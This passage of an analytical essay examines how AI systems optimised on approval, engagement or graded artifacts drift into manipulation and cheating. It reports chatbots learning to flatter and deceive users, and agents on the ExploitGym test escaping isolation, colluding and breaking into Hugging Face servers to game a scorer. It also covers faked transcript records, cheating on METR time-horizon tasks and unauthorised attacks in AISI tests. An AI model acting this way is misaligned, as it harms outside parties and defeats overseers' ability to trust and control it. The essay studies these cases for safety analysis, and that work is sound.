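None of these experiments can measure how rankers change what people write. If angry posts reach more readers, people may learn to write angrier posts, and those appear in chronological feeds too.

### Small powers and a large audience

A feed ranker has very few actions available. Instagram's orders a few hundred posts written by other people, and can't write a post, send a message or spend money. But it does this for an enormous number of people, many times a day, and their reactions determine which posts it ranks higher next. It has therefore had wide effects on what people read, and apparently some effects on what they think, despite its narrow set of actions.

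The system didn't need general planning either. The political argument in the made-up feed reached the top because a model predicted that the user would reply and a formula gave replies a high weight. Neither step required a concept of politics or a prediction of what the user would believe next month. This weakens the hope, common in discussions of tools and agents, that a system is harmless if it can only make suggestions.

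The evidence doesn't support the larger fear that AI systems will seize resources, because a ranker that orders posts can't rent servers or avoid a shutdown, and its record can't show whether a system that could do those things would. The studies of deployed feeds also don't show that any ranker has learned to change users because doing so raises its score. That has happened only in simulations, and much of what the field studies found could be a side effect of predicting users' reactions well.

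### Chatbots trained on approval

Like a feed, a chatbot trained on its users' approval produces an artifact, in this case a reply, and is scored on how the user reacts to it. A thumbs-up is closer to a grader's verdict than a click is, because the user means it as a judgement. But the user is also the person the reply is meant to help, comfort or persuade.

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model so flattering that the company began to withdraw it within days. The model praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which had probably weakened the rewards that limited flattery. Users in small live trials had liked the new version, while some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and afterwards said this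 had been the wrong decision.

The system could learn to flatter users without any long-term plan, because an agreeable answer can get a thumbs-up immediately. So restricting it to a single reply would not have removed the incentive. OpenAI changed several other things in the same update, which makes the episode weaker evidence about the effect of the ratings alone than a controlled experiment would be.

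In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.

Average ratings would barely reveal this. Suppose the vulnerable users approve of honest replies half the time and of manipulative ones 90 per cent of the time. Manipulating all of them raises the overall approval rate by only

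0.02 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.008

or 0.8 percentage points, which looks like a modest and welcome improvement. The users in this experiment were language models playing a part, and real people may be harder to read or to fool. But a developer who saw only the average would have no reason to look further.

### Leaving an effect out of the score

Developers could try to remove the reward for changing people while keeping the reward for serving them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this with the same kind of causal diagram that *Agent Incentives* uses. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to manipulate. A user's political views are an example. The agent then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action:

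- An ordinary agent maximises the expected score, given the action and the views that the action leads to.
- A path-specific agent maximises the expected score, given the action and the views that the default would have led to.

This would spoil the plan to provoke the left-wing user. If the default leaves the user's chance of clicking left-wing posts at 40 per cent, the agent values the plan at

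10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.4 = 9 clicks

and prefers the 12 it expects from left-wing posts alone. The platform pays for this, because provoking the user would really have brought in 16.

Farquhar and colleagues give a starker example, in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. A path-specific agent that treats the person's position as delicate has no incentive to push, so it takes the long path. It has no incentive to keep them out of the river either, and if they fall in by accident, it takes the short path.

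Recommender systems can also change users' interests without an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method for removing the incentive in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where it slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningful harm to accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Interests still drifted because users in the simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change it is unlikely to harm it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues think political views might be fairly stable, but say they might not be if, for instance, the posts a person finds most interesting would also radicalise them.

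The calculation also needs an estimate of how someone's views would have developed under the default. Beyond a single step, no experiment can determine this without further assumptions, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the recommendations. Developers could instead freeze a model of each user's tastes on the first day, but Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who later became interested in politics on their own would keep getting the old recommendations.

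Carroll and colleagues' penalty has a different drawback. It rewards the recommender for items that users would also have valued with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations. In their table, engagement falls from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent, though they describe the loss as slight. LinkedIn's new ranker increased time spent by about 2 per cent, so a company would be very reluctant to accept a 30 per cent loss. The penalty can also discourage changes that users would welcome, such as learning to enjoy a new kind of music.

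Ranking by what people say they want is simpler. When Milli and colleagues reordered each participant's tweets by their survey answers, the list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. This was almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with a larger supply of civil disagreement might do better. Platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks to learn from.

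Path-specific scoring is harder to apply to a chatbot rated by its users. The developer of a feed can hold a person's political views fixed and still count clicks. But a thumbs-up records the user's opinion of the reply, and flattery changes that opinion. If the developer excludes every effect that passes through that opinion, no score remains. The developer would have to get a judgement from someone else, such as a doctor who checks whether the medical advice is correct, and answering the question would then be much closer to an output task.

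## Incidents in which agents on artifact tasks acted on outside systems

An agent that can run programs may take many actions before it submits its answer, and someone who checks only the answer won't see them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers while working on tasks that asked only for a short string of text.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The flag is the artifact, so this is an output task.

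OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from each other and from the internet, but some got around both restrictions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

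After six days at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of making contact, the agents had a general way to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work to check that they had used the intended flaw. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents wanted to steal the answers, which was the more obvious explanation.

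OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check. Agents that already had the right flag would have passed without the attack, so it didn't raise their scores. The actual grader was *f*(*a*), but the agents acted on the belief that it was stricter.

To avoid judging by the artifact alone, the grader could also read the record, but agents that expected this check had a reason to falsify the record. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained faked actions, although all the faked actions they found were small tests.

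Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. They couldn't question the other model, which OpenAI never intended to release. Their numbers are probably about right, but their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

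### When a task has no solution

Some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

An impossible task removes one of the deterrents in the earlier proof example. There, an agent with a 0.6 chance of finding the proof honestly could lose that chance if the operators caught it taking extra computers. An agent with no honest chance has nothing to lose. If cheating works with probability *p*, costs *c*, and gets the agent stopped with probability *q*, it is worth trying whenever

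(1 − *q*) × *p* − *c* > 0

Suppose cheating has no downside but only a 5 per cent chance of working, and the operators catch 90 per cent of cheats. The expected score is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which is still better than zero.

OpenAI now plans to reward agents for correctly reporting that a task is broken, or for stopping safely. In this example, a reward of 0.01 for stopping would be enough. But if agents could collect it on any task, they would have a reason to give up on hard ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, legitimately solved 1.3 per cent of a set of especially hard ExploitGym problems. On those problems, a reward of 0.02 for stopping would be worth more than trying. The reward therefore has to depend on whether the task really is impossible, which is hard to establish because some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be solvable.

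### Agents that risked their own scores

Wijk and colleagues found that some agents ran experiments likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help other agents cheat. An agent that cared only about its own score, like the boxed agent described earlier, would have no reason to do this unless it expected something in return.

OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training that taught agents to work in teams. It also found that agents adopted goals from one another. One agent paused because it judged that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. A few refused, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part.

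An agent that picks up a different goal along the way is a bigger problem for confinement than one that only cheats at its task. Developers can try to work out what a task rewards, but that helps much less if the agent is pursuing something else.

### One model with three time horizons

Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol had already shown that an artifact can be misleading evidence of ability. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

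| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. They depend heavily on how cheating is counted. If a hypothetical model solves four of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails two, its success rate is 40 per cent (4/10) if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent (4/6) if the cheating attempts are excluded, and 80 per cent (8/10) if cheating counts as success. Sol also cheated on several of the longest tasks, which influence the estimate most.

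If submissions that passed by cheating counted as successes rather than failures, Sol's measured time horizon would be at least 24 times as long. Some of those submissions may have been good artifacts. A customer might be satisfied with a program the model copied, but the copy is poor evidence that the model could write a program nobody has written before.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI caught and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehavior. The July incident weakens that argument. OpenAI's monitors, which read agents' reasoning, weren't running on the ExploitGym evaluations. The company detected the activity on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

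### Two tests that rank the models differently

After the incident, OpenAI built a new test from some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, planting a second flag in a nearby service that the agent had no authority to attack. According to OpenAI's launch post for Astra, Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, while Astra did so in none. The system card gives 55.4 per cent for Sol at its highest reasoning setting.

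By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in simulations that Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Very hard ExploitGym problems | Difficult simulated security challenges |
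| Forbidden target | A planted service close to the assigned target | Outside software projects on a simulated internet |
| Surroundings | A test environment with planted services | Responses written by other language models |
| Result | Sol attacked in 48% of cases, Astra in none | Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models |

OpenAI's test closely resembles the incident that prompted it. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on planted flags, but Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The temptation in AISI's test is different, because internet access appears to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts at the challenge have failed. Skill may matter too, because Astra is the better hacker, scoring 42.4 per cent on the full ExploitGym test to Sol's 30.3.

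Astra attacked outside targets far less often when its instructions were clearer. In AISI results reported in the system card, it did so in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

Astra also often considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. AISI warns against relying on such recognition, because models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. Similarly, OpenAI's result could look too good if a model avoids the second flag because it recognises a trap. OpenAI found that Astra mostly speculated about whether the task was impossible, which makes this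 less likely.

Even a true rate close to zero might not be enough when a company runs many agents that can share what they find. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has an independent 0.01 per cent chance of finding a way out and telling the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

or about 86 per cent, yet a test of 1,000 runs would most likely record no escapes at all.

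### Open channels and missing safeguards

One response to these cases is to blame the people who set up the tests. OpenAI had switched off protections that its customers' agents normally run under. It later found that using ChatGPT's production software and instructions could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer on ExploitGym. Its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports earlier warnings, including one in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board.

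AISI had its own real incident, in which the agents didn't need to escape because AISI had deliberately given them live internet access to download tools. It asked them to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. Its instructions listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. AISI identified 19 events in which agents acted outside the intended boundary. OpenAI says two involved Sol and the rest involved another company's models. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had internet access and AISI had switched off the classifiers that screen for hacking.

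Willison is right that the set-up made trouble likely, and better isolation is an obvious precaution. But an open channel explains how an agent could reach an outside system, not why an agent asked for a flag would attack one. The argument also supports the main point, because if isolation, monitoring and clear instructions keep agents within a task, then asking only for an artifact doesn't confine them.

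### What the training rewarded

After its own investigation, OpenAI partly blamed training. During a training run that contributed to the unreleased model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour. In a related example, an agent asked to recreate a software package obtained the original and copied it into its submission. The grader judged the artifact, found nothing wrong with it and gave it a high reward.

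This could explain why agents kept going when their tasks seemed impossible. OpenAI's new test gave Sol and Astra the same kind of task, and only Sol attacked the planted service, which suggests that training also matters. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of penalising unauthorised actions. AISI's results suggest that whatever Astra learned doesn't carry over reliably to other opportunities for unauthorised action.

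There is still little direct evidence. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed", and the August investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced it. METR says a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

Training for a score can teach an agent to cheat, whether the score is based on an artifact or on a later state of the world. In an output task, the agent can still score well by taking any shortcut that produces a passing artifact, or by influencing the grader.

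### How often agents leave their tasks

These cases come from ExploitGym and AISI's challenges, which are unusual because they require agents to break into computers. An agent that attacks the wrong computer is misapplying a skill it needs for the task. The testers also chose hard problems and removed safeguards. The rates from these tests don't apply to agents that write manuals or check proofs, which have less reason to attack anything.

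OpenAI's closest estimate for ordinary work comes from replaying 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools. A monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs (about one in 1,600) and 73 of Sol's (about one in 740). In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, and Astra, without asking, gave the helper much broader permissions than it needed.

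Those rates cover a single company's coding work, and Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 per cent of runs. Even a rough rate is hard to find for agents that produce designs, reports or forecasts for outside customers, because companies report break-ins but rarely publish anything about runs without incident.

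## Whether chains of artifact tasks reach outcomes

An agent that stays within its task produces only an artifact, but many people want an outcome, such as a cure or a working business. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that people can get such outcomes by combining many limited AI tasks. If this works, nobody needs to give an AI system an outcome task.

### Drexler's AI services

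Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) treats advanced AI as a growing collection of services rather than a single mind with goals. Machine translation, for example, could become far better than any person and remain safe. In Richard Ngo's summary, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), each service performs a bounded task with bounded resources and works only for success in its current episode. Developing new services is also a service, so the collection could eventually cover every task people can do.

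A later essay by Drexler, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, explains how to combine the services. The model is the way human institutions handle large projects such as a Moon landing:

1. Several AI systems propose competing plans and criticise one another's.
2. People choose a plan, while other AI systems point out problems and trade-offs.
3. Specialised systems carry out parts of the plan, each with a fixed scope and budget.
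4. People and AI systems assess the results and revise the plan.

Drexler argues that bounded tasks don't give a system reasons to gather power, because finishing on time and within budget means using fewer resources. This holds only if the budget covers everything the system uses. For example, a budget wouldn't deter the proof-seeking agent described earlier from taking computers that don't count toward that budget.

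Drexler also expects opposed roles, such as competitor, critic and monitor, to keep AI systems from colluding. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated, but nearly all were copies of one model doing the same kind of task, which is very different from his design. The attack is better evidence that developers have to enforce the limits on communication that his design also relies on.

### Can the work be divided?

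Ngo thinks more powerful individual services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

Some work is hard to divide among services. While writing his critique, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He doubts that one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. Developers could let a system learn its own division of labour, but people might then not know what each part does, and Drexler's approach depends on every service having a known task.

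Ngo also expected services that need similar abilities to merge, and they largely have. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that the 2019 report neglected foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many jobs. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has written Lean proofs, run a simulated coffee roaster and solved hacking problems.

In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler admits that he had no idea how general language models would become, but he thinks the broader picture has held up. He now expects large models to specialise in coordinating smaller ones, partly because smaller models take much less computing to train. The computing needed grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so the amount that trains one model with 500 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each.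 These figures leave out the experts and data that each speciality needs, and Drexler says this need has held specialisation back.

Even if one general model does everything, people can still give it many separate, limited tasks. The merging of services is therefore stronger evidence against Drexler's forecast about technology than against his proposal for organising work.

### Tools in competition with agents

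Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems which only advise people will lose to systems that act. A driver who asks for directions wants to reach the destination, so a car that drives itself there is worth more than a good map.

People also slow a process down. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, improving the software can't make those decisions more than twice as fast. Human judgement can become a handicap too. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

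Gwern also argues that acting helps a system learn. A drug-screening tool might learn from a fixed set of chemical structures, whereas an agent could choose which compound to test next. An agent can also choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help.

The argument about speed is convincing for trading but much weaker where real-world processes are slow. Suppose a drug company's board spends a month on each of three decisions about whether to continue with a drug. If development takes ten years, replacing the board with an AI system would save only 2.5 per cent of that time. The company might still do this to get better decisions, but it would have little reason to do it for speed. Drexler similarly argues that competition gives organisations little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Gwern accepts that regulation and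 the fear of rare disasters may delay the move to agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

### From a target to an approved drug

Getting a drug approved is an outcome task, but AI systems could do much of the work as output tasks.

| Link | Kind | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Artifact | A written case that acting on a certain protein will treat the disease |
| Molecule | Artifact | A structure that acts on the protein and looks safe enough to test |
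| Trial protocol | Artifact | A plan for who gets which dose and what doctors will measure |
| Trial | Event | Patients take the drug and doctors record what happens |
| Filing | Artifact | An application to the regulator, based on the trial data |
| Approval | Event | The regulator decides that the drug may be sold |

The trial link usually has three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and phase III tests this in many more patients. The biotechnology trade association BIO and two partner firms published success rates in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021). They found that 52.0 per cent of drugs moved on from phase I, 28.9 per cent from phase II and 57.8 per cent from phase III, and that regulators approved 90.6 per cent of filings. A drug entering phase I therefore had a chance of approval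 of

0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079

or 7.9 per cent. The next table shows how much better artifacts could raise it.

| Improvement | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| None | 7.9% |
| Every filing succeeds | 8.7% |
| Every filing succeeds and every drug passes phase I | 16.7% |
| Every filing succeeds and no drug fails for being unsafe or ineffective | About 66% |

The last row uses a 2016 review by Richard Harrison in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, which attributed 76 per cent of phase II and III failures to problems with safety or effectiveness. The calculation applies that share to all three phases and leaves other failures, such as those caused by a change in company strategy, unchanged.

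Most of the possible gain therefore depends on knowing in advance what a drug will do in patients. Naming a good target is an output task, because whether acting on a protein treats a disease is a fact about the human body. But naming a perfect target would require knowledge that people currently get from later steps in the chain, since much of the best evidence about targets comes from trials.

Better artifacts would do less for speed. BIO's report gives an average of 10.5 years from the start of phase I to approval. If the work before phase I takes another five years, an AI system that did all of it instantly would make the whole process

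15.5 / 10.5 ≈ 1.5

times as fast. Companies could still get more approvals from the same number of trials. At a success rate of 7.9 per cent, they have to start trials of about 13 drugs for each approval, compared with six at 16.7 per cent.

The clinical record of AI-designed drugs is encouraging but short. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 21 successes in 24 phase I trials and 4 in 10 phase II trials. The phase I rate is well above BIO's average, which suggests that AI helps to design safe molecules. The phase II results are compatible with a true success rate from about 17 to 69 per cent, so they are very weak evidence on whether AI picks better targets.

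Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a more direct test because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to find both the target and the molecule. In a 12-week phase II trial with 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres among patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among those on a placebo. The trial was small and mainly tested safety, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the benefit.

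Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug designed with software that combines physics and machine learning, had got further. Takeda, which owns the drug, announced in December 2025 that zasocitinib had met its main goals in phase III trials. But it acts on a protein that an approved drug already targeted, so its success shows more about designing molecules than about finding targets. Regulators had approved neither drug by the end of 2025.

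### Going around the slowest link

Drexler warns in *The Bypass Principle* (2025) that people treat visible obstacles as more fixed than they are. AI can split a job into parts and automate most of them, or help new firms replace inflexible ones. It can design products to meet regulations from the start, and find countries whose rules allow the work. Drexler points out that automating 90 per cent of a production system could make human effort go about ten times as far, even if nobody automates the rest.

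AI can be useful even if one step can't be automated, but saving nine-tenths of the human effort doesn't mean saving nine-tenths of the time. A company can run its trial in another country, write the protocol in a day and recruit patients faster, but it will still need a year to find out whether the drug's effect lasts a year. To remove that wait, regulators would have to accept an earlier sign of success, such as a blood test that predicts how patients will do, and researchers usually need long trials to establish that the sign is reliable.

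Bypassing obstacles can also remove protection. Drexler ends the essay by warning that "obstacles to achievement have also blocked folly", which applies to a drug company looking for the least demanding regulator.

### Ten links and one check

Long chains also fail more often. If each of ten links has an independent 95 per cent chance of working, the whole chain works with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

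or 60 per cent. People can catch errors by checking every link, but this takes time. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model how a firm would weigh the two. In one of their examples, a person does the first and last of five steps, AI does the three in between, and the person checks only what comes out of the third AI step.

The firm pays for one check however long the chain of AI steps is. Adding a neighbouring step to the chain only makes it somewhat less reliable, while giving that step to a person breaks the chain and may require another check. A firm can therefore save money by giving AI a step that a person would do better. The data that Demirer and colleagues examined fit this model, since AI was more likely to carry out a step if it also carried out the neighbouring ones.

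Checking only the final result can save a lot of time. In a made-up case, the AI gets each of ten steps right 95 per cent of the time, and so the whole chain right about 60 per cent of the time. A check takes ten minutes and catches every error, and running the AI takes almost no time. Checking each step, and having the AI repeat any that fail, takes 10 / 0.95 ≈ 10.5 checks on average, or 105 minutes. Checking only the final result, and rerunning the whole chain if it is wrong, takes 1 / 0.60 ≈ 1.7 checks on average, or 17 minutes. Checking only at the end is faster as long as each step is more than about 77 per cent reliable.

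These assumptions fit a report or a small program much better than a drug. The final check on a drug target and a molecule is a clinical trial, which takes years and puts patients at risk, so a drug company has good reason to examine every artifact that leads to the trial. A final check can also miss how a result was produced, as OpenAI's grader did when it rewarded the copied software package.

### More code without more downloads

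Researchers can look for a gap between output and outcome in software, where they can count both the code programmers produce and the people who download it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. At one firm, He and colleagues (2026) found that pull requests (proposed code changes) reached 2.09 times their baseline.

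Coding activity and releases both measure artifacts, so the fall from 180 to 30 per cent is a gap between work in progress and finished work. A slow link could explain it. Suppose that writing code used to take 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, and AI made this part 2.8 times as fast without speeding up design, testing or anything else. Releases would then come

1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) ≈ 1.3

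times as often, which matches the 30 per cent rise. This doesn't show that the explanation is right, since 180 per cent is the top of the range, and programmers who use AI may also split the same work into more pieces.

Only the downloads depend on what other people do, and there are several possible reasons why they didn't keep up:

- **Lag.** New software takes time to find users. If this is the reason, downloads should catch up as the releases get older.
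- **Weak demand.** People may already have enough programs of that kind. If total downloads stayed the same while releases rose by 30 per cent, the average release would get 23 per cent fewer.
- **Minor releases.** The additional releases may be small updates that give nobody a new reason to download the program.
- **Uncounted use.** A program that someone writes for their own office can be very useful without a single public download.

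If the explanation is a lag, the outcome is only late, but if it is weak demand, more code won't produce the outcome. If the explanation is uncounted use, downloads are a poor measure of the outcome.

The pull requests provide even less evidence about outcomes, because programmers submit them before any customer uses the change. A firm could learn more by giving AI tools to randomly chosen product teams and comparing how many customers each product keeps over the next year or two. Few firms would want to wait that long before giving the tools to everyone.

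### Who steers the chain

A chain made up entirely of output tasks can still be directed at an outcome, because someone has to choose the next task after seeing how the last one turned out. If a phase II trial finds that a drug helps only patients over 60, the company could run a new trial in older patients, try a higher dose or give up on the drug.

Managers might choose an option after reading an AI system's forecast for each one. They keep control of the chain if the company judges the system on the accuracy of its forecasts for the options the company tries. Drexler also favours scoring advice as if the client had already accepted it, but warns that competition may still reward advice that appeals to clients for the wrong reasons.

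Alternatively, developers might have a planning system choose the next step and train it on whether the drug wins approval. The planner then has an outcome task, although the systems working for it only write documents. It could raise the chance of approval by choosing a measure of success that is easy to improve but matters little to patients, or by having the filing describe a side effect so that reviewers are likely to overlook it.

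Ngo expects chains to need a planner of this kind, because combining services to solve a new problem takes a broad understanding of the world. The planner would probably also need very long episodes to carry out and monitor complicated plans, so it would lack the short horizon that keeps the other services bounded. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the planner into bounded services too, in which case the question is again whether divided systems can compete.

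Drexler recognises some of this danger, writing in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that a model specialised in coordination "could direct enormous AI resources" while having minimal capabilities of its own. He suggests restricting what such a model knows and monitoring how it coordinates other systems. Both precautions would help people notice a bad plan, but they don't change what the planner gains from one.

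A planner that only makes proposals can still end up with more control. *Tools want to become agents* points out that an AI system may be the most effective resource its owner has, so the best plan for almost any goal may be to let the AI pursue that goal itself. The system can recommend this without wanting power, and the owner may have good reasons to agree. The founders of Andon Market chose this arrangement from the start when they asked Luna to make a profit.

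People can also lose control gradually as they cut costs. When a firm saves money by linking more AI tasks together without checks between them, it removes the points where an employee would have seen the work. The manager who signs the final drug application is still formally in charge, but may know nothing about how the AI chose the dose or the patients. Ngo expects firms to go further and drop a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's strategy, leaving a system with a goal like maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

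A drug company can keep people making the decisions that are hardest to reverse, such as giving a new molecule to the first volunteer, because a month of discussion is short compared with a trial. A trading firm that paused for even a minute would lose the trade, so competition will probably remove people from trading firms' chains of tasks before it removes them from drug companies'.
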